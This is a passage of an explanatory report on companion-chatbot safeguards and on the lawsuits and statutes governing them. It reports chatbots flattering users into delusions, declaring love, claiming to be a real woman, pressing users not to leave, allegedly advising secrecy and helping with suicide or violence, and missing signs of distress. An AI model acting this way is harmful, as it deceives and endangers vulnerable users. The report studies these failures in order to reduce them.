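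| Barring minors | The user's stated or estimated age | Ends the chats instead | None yet |

### Crisis protocols and the problem of refusal

When software detects signs of suicidal or violent intent, a crisis protocol may show the user a helpline number, steer the chatbot towards discouraging the plan or stop it from discussing the subject. The protocol can only work if the software detects these signs. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* describes a test by Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, in which experts used teenage accounts to send thousands of messages showing distress. ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude all failed to detect the distress reliably. Morrin and colleagues also note that the psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, which leaves software little to detect.

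Even when the danger is obvious, a chatbot may not direct the user to help. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that general-purpose chatbots failed to suggest a suitable resource in about 25% of conversations with simulated teenagers. Companion chatbots did worse on this and four other measures, including empathy.

Newer models discourage harm more often. In the replayed logs, GPT-5.4 did so in 63.2% of the scored replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots. But GPT-5.4 became less likely to discourage violence when Moore and colleagues gave it more of the earlier conversation.

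Critics of strict protocols worry that an abrupt refusal may end the only conversation a desperate person is having. Morrin and colleagues compare such a refusal to a psychotherapist walking out. They point out that people who call crisis lines often improve during the call, and that patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse. Those patients may have been doing badly already, so this evidence doesn't prove that refusals are harmful, but companies shouldn't assume they are safe.

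A chatbot can decline to help with a plan without rejecting the person, for example by then asking what happened that day. In the replayed logs, safer models already seem to do something like this. Only 5.4% of all replies were refusals, and the rate differed little between models, so refusing more often can't be the main reason GPT-5.4 did better.

Companies could also check the chatbot's replies before users see them. Weilnhammer and colleagues took 482 conversations in which a chatbot had given a seriously concerning reply. They replaced the first such reply with a safer one, then continued both versions of the conversation. Over the next five turns, replies in the corrected version scored about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading. This is a modest gain from changing one message, and a service that checked every reply might achieve more.

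No filter will catch everything, so a chatbot also needs to recover after a bad reply. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing recovery separately, because in their logs one delusional reply made further ones more likely. They also think safeguards should detect beliefs that escalate gradually, since each message may seem acceptable on its own.

Almost all of this evidence is about what chatbots say rather than what happens to users. OpenAI says that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help, but he still died by suicide. To judge a protocol that refers users to a helpline, researchers would need to know how many people contacted the helpline and what happened to them afterwards.

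### Reminders to take a break

A break reminder appears after a user has been chatting for a while. It may help someone who has lost track of time, but the user can easily dismiss it. A simple timer also triggers the same reminder for someone planning a holiday as for someone who hasn't slept for three days.

The closest evidence comes from other apps. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of endless scrolling on short-video apps, warns that people may start to ignore a fixed intervention once the novelty fades. The researchers tested features that gradually make scrolling harder instead of interrupting it with a pop-up. A chatbot could similarly reply more slowly late at night, but nobody knows whether this would get users to go to bed or only annoy them.

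A company could start by making sure its chatbot doesn't counteract the reminder by pressing the user to stay, as five companion apps often did in De Freitas and colleagues' study of goodbyes.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some services tell users at the start of a chat, or every few hours, that they are talking to a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a label makes a chatbot less persuasive. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups, all of which talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and hide that aim.

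People moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale without a label and 13.1 points with the label, so the label made no meaningful difference. When people also saw the instructions, they moved only 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group knew this, including those who saw no label. The instructions did give them new information by explaining the chatbot's goal. A companion app could likewise warn users that its chatbot tends to agree with them. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew about the flattery spiralled less often, but nobody has tried such a warning on real companion users. Its effect might also fade with repetition.

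Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could even harm them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. If a chatbot is a lonely person's only source of support, a reminder may make them feel lonelier. In extreme cases, the researchers fear, it could encourage someone to consider suicide as a way to join the chatbot.

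Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have not tested whether reminders cause this distress. They want research on when to send or pause reminders, and don't oppose all of them. A service could, for example, hold back a reminder while a user describes a bereavement and show it at the start of the next chat.

Some users need to be told that a chatbot is not human. Thongbue Wongbandue set out to visit a chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman. For someone like him, it may matter even more that the chatbot never claims to be human, because its messages can contradict a label at the top of the screen.

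### Chatbots that don't say "I love you"

The replayed logs show that companies can, at least in part, train or instruct a chatbot not to claim feelings or declare love. Moore and colleagues found relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest in the user, in 36.0% of GPT-4o's replies and 11.1% of GPT-5.4's. The rate was 53.4% for one version of Grok 4.20 and 27.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, about twice that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

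Role-play makes a rule against claiming sentience hard to enforce. Alibaba's Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it replies. In one case, the reasoning included a note that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love. A user who believes the story may not notice the distinction.

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, colder chatbots slightly reduced users' attachment but did not improve their emotional health. A colder companion may also give less comfort. A company might keep most of that comfort by making a chatbot that is kind but doesn't claim to be in love, though this needs testing.

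### Forgetting, and stopping

Keeping memory off by default should stop a false belief from carrying over automatically between conversations, unless the user turns memory on. It doesn't help within a single long conversation, though, and determined users can paste in a file that restores the chatbot's old persona.

Moore and colleagues varied how much of the earlier conversation a model received. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of relationship-building replies by about 6, even after the researchers adjusted for the chatbot's earlier behaviour. They did not test memory features, but it seems likely that saved memories would sometimes have a similar effect.

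Switching memory off also makes warning signs easier to miss. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks a worrying question on Thursday, a chatbot without memory can't connect the two. A service could keep a record of safety concerns but not of romantic history or grand theories, although many users would understandably object to a chatbot that remembered only their worst moments.

A limit on long sessions targets the same problem more directly. In the tests on extremism, the average risk score for mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 by the end. Microsoft's 2023 cap on Bing conversations shows that a company can impose a limit quickly. But users can open a new chat or switch to another app. A hard limit may also cut someone off during a crisis, just as a refusal can. A limit that warns users first and exempts crises would be safer, but easier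 to get around.

### Telling a parent or a friend

Unlike the other safeguards, an alert brings in another person. This could matter because the families of Adam Raine and Bowen Wan allege that ChatGPT advised secrecy. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that parents who have linked their account to their child's can receive notifications in a limited set of high-risk situations. The company is adding notifications about eating disorders, the subject on which Replika did worst. A service could let adult users name a trusted friend or relative for it to contact.

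Alerts to parents fail if the software misses the danger, the parent never linked the accounts or the teenager opens another account. They can also go to the wrong person, such as an abusive parent. Parents who get frequent false alarms could start to ignore the real ones.

Alerts may also deter people from confiding at all. Campos-Castillo says that young people confide in chatbots partly because they don't expect a chatbot to turn the whole school against them. A teenager who expects the chatbot to tell her mother may say nothing, or may move to an app with no safeguards.

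A serious objection to alerts is that they may deter users from telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. But telling a chatbot may do little good if nobody acts on it, as Kentucky alleges happened with Juliana Peralta. A company can reduce the deterrent effect by sending alerts only when there is serious danger, explaining the rule in advance and sharing as little of the conversation as possible. OpenAI says it limits what it shares. Researchers could measure any remaining deterrence by introducing alerts for some users before others and comparing how often each group mentions suicidal thoughts.

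### Barring teenagers or giving them a different chatbot

Since November 2025 Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. OpenAI still lets teenagers chat, but since August 2026 it has moved them to a more restricted version called ChatGPT for Teens.

OpenAI automatically moves users to a teenage version of ChatGPT if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. This version includes break reminders and repeated cues that ChatGPT is an AI. Its rules ban romantic role-play and also forbid the chatbot to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents can set quiet hours and, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, manage saved memories. The product therefore combines most of the eight safeguards, so it will be hard to tell which of them work.

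Barring minors is simpler and, if it works, ends the open-ended chats in which the risk arises. But both approaches depend on knowing a user's age. Kentucky says children can still get into Character.AI with a false birth date, and TechRepublic reports that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems can make mistakes. Barred teenagers may also move to an app with weaker safeguards or feel, as some Character.AI users said, that they have lost the only one who listens. Neither approach protects adults, who made up six of the eight people in the best-known cases.

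OpenAI has begun publishing tests of how its models reply to teenagers about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Its announcement has no figures on whether teenagers who use the new version sleep more, see their friends more or harm themselves less.

### Finding out whether users are safer

Companies could answer some of these questions quickly by showing different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Suppose 5% of people who see a helpline message tap on it, and a kinder message would raise this to 6%. A company would need about 8,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could run such a test in less than a day, based on its 2025 estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning.

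Tapping a link doesn't show that somebody got help, so the company would also need to follow up with users who consent. Morrin and colleagues propose supervised experiments that compare levels of sycophancy and ways of ending a dangerous conversation, then track what people do.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s may have created a useful experiment. When it took effect, 17-year-olds lost these chats while otherwise similar 18-year-olds kept them. With consent, researchers could compare the two groups' sleep, friendships and hospital visits over the following months. Some 17-year-olds will have lied about their age or turned 18 soon afterwards, which would make any effect look smaller than it was. But the comparison would include heavy users of a real companion app, whom most trials have left out.

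## Who should be held responsible, and under what rules

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats without a court order. Courts can make a company pay for past harm, and legislatures can set rules for every company. American courts are still working out when a chatbot company is liable for what a user does. Legislators have moved faster, but they have mostly written rules to protect children.

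### What a claimant has to prove

Most of the American lawsuits rely on three kinds of claim, which differ in what the claimant has to prove.

| Claim | What the company did wrong | What the claimant must prove about causation |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Sold a product with a defective design or an inadequate warning, even if it took care | The defect caused the injury |
| Negligence | Failed to take reasonable care | The carelessness caused an injury that the company could have foreseen |
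| Consumer protection, brought by a customer | Misled customers or treated them unfairly | The conduct caused the customer a loss |
| Consumer protection, brought by a state | The same | Often nothing about any particular person's injury |

Lawyers sometimes add more dramatic claims. The allegations in the seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 include assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

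In a civil case, the claimant has to show that the company's wrongdoing more likely than not caused the harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the wrongdoing. Marta's sister could not answer that from a chat log. California juries decide whether the wrongdoing was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one.

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so the defendant was not considered its legal cause. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does. Families who sue a chatbot company therefore need to persuade the court that the company had a similar duty, or that the death was a foreseeable result of the product's design.

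A user's earlier illness is not a complete defence. Under the eggshell skull rule, someone who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for all the resulting harm. But the claimant must still prove that the defendant caused it, so OpenAI's evidence that Adam Raine had been suicidal for years remains relevant.

Statistics about users in general will rarely be enough to show that a chatbot caused a particular death. Suppose a chatbot raised its users' risk of suicide by 5%. Out of every 105 suicides among them, 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death would be 5 in 105, or just under 5%. That chance would exceed the 50% needed to win a lawsuit only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. A service as large as ChatGPT could therefore cause many deaths without any family being able to win on statistics alone. Each family needs evidence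 about its own case, and most of that evidence is in the chat log.

### The Setzer ruling

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, could go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). Judges must assume at this stage that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so she made no finding on whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

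Character.AI's maker argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as earlier courts had let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the company had not explained how its characters were like those in games in the ways that matter. Games are protected because they communicate ideas, and she doubted whether anyone was communicating an idea through text put together by a language model. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that an algorithm written to remove posts with a certain message carries out a human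 choice, but that this might not be true when people leave it to a language model to determine which posts are hateful.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the judge's ruling on chatbot speech plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. He thinks she could have asked who was speaking, and points out that Barrett's remarks were not binding law. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling was wrong, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes the judge's analysis as cursory.

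Goldman is probably right that a court will eventually treat at least some chatbot output as speech. Engineers and users choose a character's personality, even if nobody chooses its exact words. But companies could still be liable, as people sometimes are for what they say. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. Under that approach, a chatbot's agreement with a user's suicidal thoughts would have more protection than its help in planning a suicide.

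Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, since strict liability doesn't apply to services or ideas. She ruled that it was, but only for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman thinks this distinction fails, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it says to people. The distinction works reasonably well for age checks and parental alerts but badly for sycophancy, a design choice that users encounter only in what the app says.

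The judge found that Character.AI's maker had a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. She also let Garcia argue that the company should have warned her, since Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. The only claim to fail was intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

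Google also remained in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model, knew from its own researchers that such models could mislead users, and supplied computing services tailored to the start-up. The judge thought this could amount to helping distribute a product Google knew was defective. Google might have rebutted these allegations with evidence at a later stage. Goldman warns that if other courts follow the judge, any company that lets others build apps on its model might be held responsible for those apps.

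It never had to, because Garcia's case settled in January 2026. New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* notes that Character.AI and Google settled several other suits over minors at about the same time. Settlements can bring families money and end litigation, but they leave the legal questions undecided and usually keep the evidence out of public view. Other judges don't have to follow Conway's order.

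The argument over speech is now part of a federal lawsuit about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A widow alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

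California courts have combined many of the private suits against OpenAI into a single coordinated proceeding, so one judge can manage shared questions such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over. Private suits against Character.AI face an obstacle in American bankruptcy law, which automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company that files for bankruptcy. States can generally continue to enforce their laws against such a company.

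### Eight states sue OpenAI

Kentucky was the first state to sue over a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Florida wants a court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance, the legal term for something that harms the community at large.

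On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and other customers by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it was not. As evidence of harm, the states cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly helped with violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. They also describe ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as ways of making users dependent.

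Other charges have little to do with companionship. The states accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. The company also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures suggest that most teenagers use it in ordinary ways, but they give little information about the few who talk to it for hours. Someone who does homework with ChatGPT can also confide in it. A spokesperson said OpenAI wants policies that apply to the entire industry, "not just one company".

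Because the states are suing for deception, they can win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. That makes their cases easier to win than the families' cases, but a victory would be weak evidence about what chatbots do to people. OpenAI's records could be more informative than the verdicts. In June, 42 state attorneys general demanded records on how the company keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. If OpenAI has internally tested how flattery affects what users do, these investigators may be the first outsiders to read the results.

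### What the new statutes require

Lawsuits come after the harm. California and New York have also passed laws that tell companies what to do beforehand.

| | California's SB 243 | California's SB 1119 | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Main beneficiaries | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Under-18s | Under-18s |
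| Age assurance | None | Establish each user's age or treat everyone as a child | Establish a user's age before offering a banned feature |
| Flattery | No rule | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | Banned |
| Claims of emotion | No specific rule | Reasonable measures to prevent them | Banned |
| Memory | No rule | Off by default, with some leeway for ages 16 and 17 | No use of personal details from earlier sessions |
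| Time limits | A reminder every three hours for known minors | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this | None |
| Independent audits | None | By 2029 for large companies | None |
| Who can sue | Injured users | Public prosecutors and harmed children | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Damages, or penalties of up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | Penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages |

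California's SB 243 mostly requires disclosure and a crisis protocol. A company has to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. It must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and it must publish the details. These duties cover adults as well as children.

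In the same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a stricter children's bill. In a message the California Legislature later reprinted, he wrote that he wanted to protect children without effectively banning them from using the technology, and he promised a new bill. He signed SB 1119 in September 2026.

SB 1119 requires a company that lets children use its chatbots to assess the risks to them, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, before releasing a new chatbot or substantially changing an old one. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or violence, simulating romance, discouraging breaks, or persuading a child not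 to tell a suitable adult about a health or safety concern.

As written, California's two laws seem to leave a six-month gap in the extra rules for minors. SB 1119 repeals SB 243's version of those rules, including the reminder every three hours. The repeal appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacements do not start until 1 July. SB 243's crisis protocol will still apply to everyone during the gap.

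New York regulates the conversation more directly. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans twelve features for under-18s. A chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, even as a fictional character
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- present personal opinions or make emotional appeals
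- flatter the user or be sycophantic
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response
- use health or other personal details from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general bans by regulation
- endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
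- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
- put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

The first of these appears to end most character role-play for minors, since a chatbot that plays Sherlock Holmes for a 15-year-old is presenting itself as a fictional human. The ban on encouraging secrecy is easier to defend. It addresses what the parents of Adam Raine and Bowen Wan allege, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a chatbot to tell a child to hide a conversation.

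New York's rule on memory could make children less safe because it has no exception for warning signs, such as an earlier mention of suicidal thoughts. California's definition of memory, by contrast, excludes information that a company needs to keep a child safe. New York's list also omits violence against other people, which California's law covers.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

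*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) reports that 15 states had passed laws about chatbots by late August 2026. By then, the House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, which includes reminders every three hours that a chatbot is not human. Senate committees had approved two other bills, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is stricter than any of these. It would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification for chatbot accounts, and make it a crime for companies to offer chatbots that encourage minors to engage in sexual conduct or that encourage suicide. Gluck and Fryc's tracker covers bills that have passed at least one chamber and does not list the GUARD Act, so the bill had probably not passed the House or the Senate by the tracker's date.

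The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry is a study, though the commission can use what it learns to bring cases. A similar commission study of social media began in December 2020 and took almost four years to produce a report.

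### Rules in other countries

China's draft rules of December 2025 for human-like AI covered adults as well as children. They would have required companies to watch for signs of emotional dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over the conversation when a user expressed suicidal intent. The draft was much more protective than anything in California or New York, but it would also have required companies to monitor users' emotions closely, in a country where the state has wide access to private data.

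The European Union relies on broader laws. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, whatever the user's age. That could cover a chatbot that pressured someone to stop taking medication, but a regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative rather than careless.

A new EU directive on product liability may matter more to families. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and recognises medically confirmed psychological harm. If a case's complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume causation once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption, which gives it a stronger reason to produce evidence, most of which it holds.

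Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. It covers services where users share chatbots they have made, but not every private conversation with a chatbot. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap. Australia's rules are more specific. Since March 2026 its industry codes have required companion services to protect children from sexual conversations and material that encourages self-harm. Its online safety regulator has also legally required four companion companies to explain how they protect children.

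### Vague terms

Companies object that they can't obey rules they can't interpret. If a 15-year-old shows a chatbot a poem and it replies that the last line is lovely, the reply might be flattery, a personal opinion or ordinary politeness. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, interviewed for *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), said several of New York's categories were broad or undefined and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

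The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* made a similar complaint about an earlier draft. It argued that the bill would also cover educational and research tools, and would in effect ban minors from technology they increasingly need.

Supporters can reply that New York's attorney general can issue clarifying regulations, and that many laws begin with broad terms such as "reasonable care". Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly passed the bill unanimously, so lawmakers evidently found the case for acting strong.

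The companies still have the better argument about flattery. Even researchers studying real chat logs had trouble telling flattery from ordinary listening. Penalties of up to $25,000 per violation may lead a cautious company to make its chatbot cold towards every teenager. California's wording, praise "disproportionate to the context", is also open to dispute, but the rule requires only reasonable measures, which allows for honest mistakes.

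### Age checks on adults

A company can't treat children differently without finding out which users are adults. Some adults will have to show identification or let software estimate their age from their face before they can talk freely about their health or marriage. If a company keeps that information, hackers can steal it.

California and New York have both tried to limit this. In California, a phone's operating system will pass on the user's age bracket, so an adult who uses an app may not have to prove anything to the chatbot company. According to Eichen and Leong, web browsers are the harder case, where proposed state rules would allow facial analysis, identity documents or cryptographic proof of age but not a user's own word. New York requires at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies there must also delete the information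 after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

Goldman goes further and argues that the First Amendment forbids compulsory age checks online "until we hear otherwise". A month after the Setzer ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The decision undermines his claim as a general rule, but the law concerned material the state may already keep from children. Conversations about homework or grief don't fall into that category, so the courts could still reject age checks for chatbots.

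### Free speech

In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed only a correlation between the games and aggression. If courts decide that chatbot output is speech, New York may also have to prove that opinions, flattery and expressions of emotion cause harm to children. The chatbot experiments are better than California's studies in one respect, because researchers randomly varied what people read. But the experiments mostly tested adults and measured mild outcomes.

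States can reply that a chatbot is a commercial product that responds to one child at a time, adapts to that child and can continue for months, unlike a game that is the same for everyone. They can also point out that many of the rules don't target ideas. For example, a two-hour daily limit applies whatever the chatbot writes. Time limits, risk assessments and audits are therefore likely to be easier to defend in court than New York's ban on personal opinions.

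### Conflicting state rules

Gluck and Fryc were tracking 98 bills in 34 states. Some states call for reminders every three hours, and others call for hourly reminders for minors. California's law lets a parent turn on a chatbot's memory for a child, while New York bars the chatbot from using personal details from an earlier session, regardless of the parent's wishes. A company can keep a different version for each state or apply the strictest rules everywhere. The second option would let one state's legislature decide for the whole country. Levy notes that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

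A good federal law would be simpler, but for now the alternative to state laws may be no law at all. State laws also conflict less than you might expect from the number of bills. For example, Eichen and Leong expect much the same age checks to satisfy both California and Colorado. Some business groups also accept the need for rules. CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the March version of the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it an important step in the right direction.

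### Little protection for adults

Stein-Erik Soelberg, Thongbue Wongbandue and Bowen Wan were adults, like most of the people in the best-known cases, so neither of the 2026 laws would have required special protection for them. Adults would benefit from the children's rules only if a company applied those rules to everyone or if the adults declined to have their age checked.

The usual reply is that adults have the right to make their own choices, including foolish ones. A widower who enjoys two hours a night with an affectionate chatbot shouldn't need the state's permission. Adults can also sue, though a lawsuit comes too late for someone who has died. SB 243 gives them a crisis protocol, but it is about suicide and self-harm, so it would not have helped Wan or Wongbandue.

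Some rules would protect adults without restricting their choices. Few people would lose anything of value if chatbots were barred from seriously insisting that they were a real woman with an apartment, or from advising a patient to hide a change of medication from her doctor. A legislature could extend those two prohibitions to everyone, with an exception for role-play that the user has clearly requested. Limits on how affectionate a chatbot can be, or how long people can use it, are much harder to justify for adults, especially since there is little evidence that they would prevent harm.

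### Rules that would produce better evidence

California's laws will soon oblige companies to collect or publish information that outsiders have never had.

| Rule | Starts | What it will produce | What will still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reports under SB 243 | July 2027 | The number of times each company referred users to a crisis service | The number of users, the detector's errors and what happened to the users |
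| Preserved chat logs under SB 1119 | July 2027 | Records of children whom the company knows to have been in serious danger, kept for at least three years | Adults, and similar children who came to no harm |
| Complaints to the attorney general under SB 1119 | By January 2028 | Reports of suspected harm | How common the harm is |
| Audits under SB 1119 | By January 2029 | A confidential report and a short public summary | Small companies, and any direct measure of harm |

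The annual reports will be difficult to interpret. If a company's referrals double, its users may be more distressed, or its software may be detecting more of the distressed users or raising more false alarms. Legislators could solve much of this problem by also requiring companies to report their number of users, estimated error rates and separate figures for adults and children. The law already requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, so they should have some of this information.

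A more serious gap is that the audits exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million until 2032. In its best month, Character.AI was earning at a rate of about $64 million a year, so it would be exempt. The audits will cover large companies such as OpenAI and Google but probably miss most dedicated companion apps, where nobody has yet estimated how often harm occurs. The exemption spares small companies a large expense, but the state could instead require a cheaper audit of any app with many young users, whatever its revenue.

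Preserving logs may be the most useful of these rules for individual cases, because families often have only fragments of the conversations. But logs collected only from children in danger are unrepresentative, as are the logs from support groups. Researchers also need a random sample of logs from other users, and SB 1119 does not give them access to any logs.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study the risks these services create. Legislators could write a similar rule for chatbots.

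Legislators could also plan the new limits as an experiment. On 1 July 2027, children in California will by default lose long sessions, chatbot memory and push notifications, while adults and children in many other states may keep them. Researchers could compare how often 16- and 17-year-olds go to hospital for self-harm before and after that date, in California and elsewhere. The comparison would fail if companies changed their products nationwide on the same day. To prevent that, a state could ask companies to introduce the new settings in stages, starting with randomly chosen accounts.
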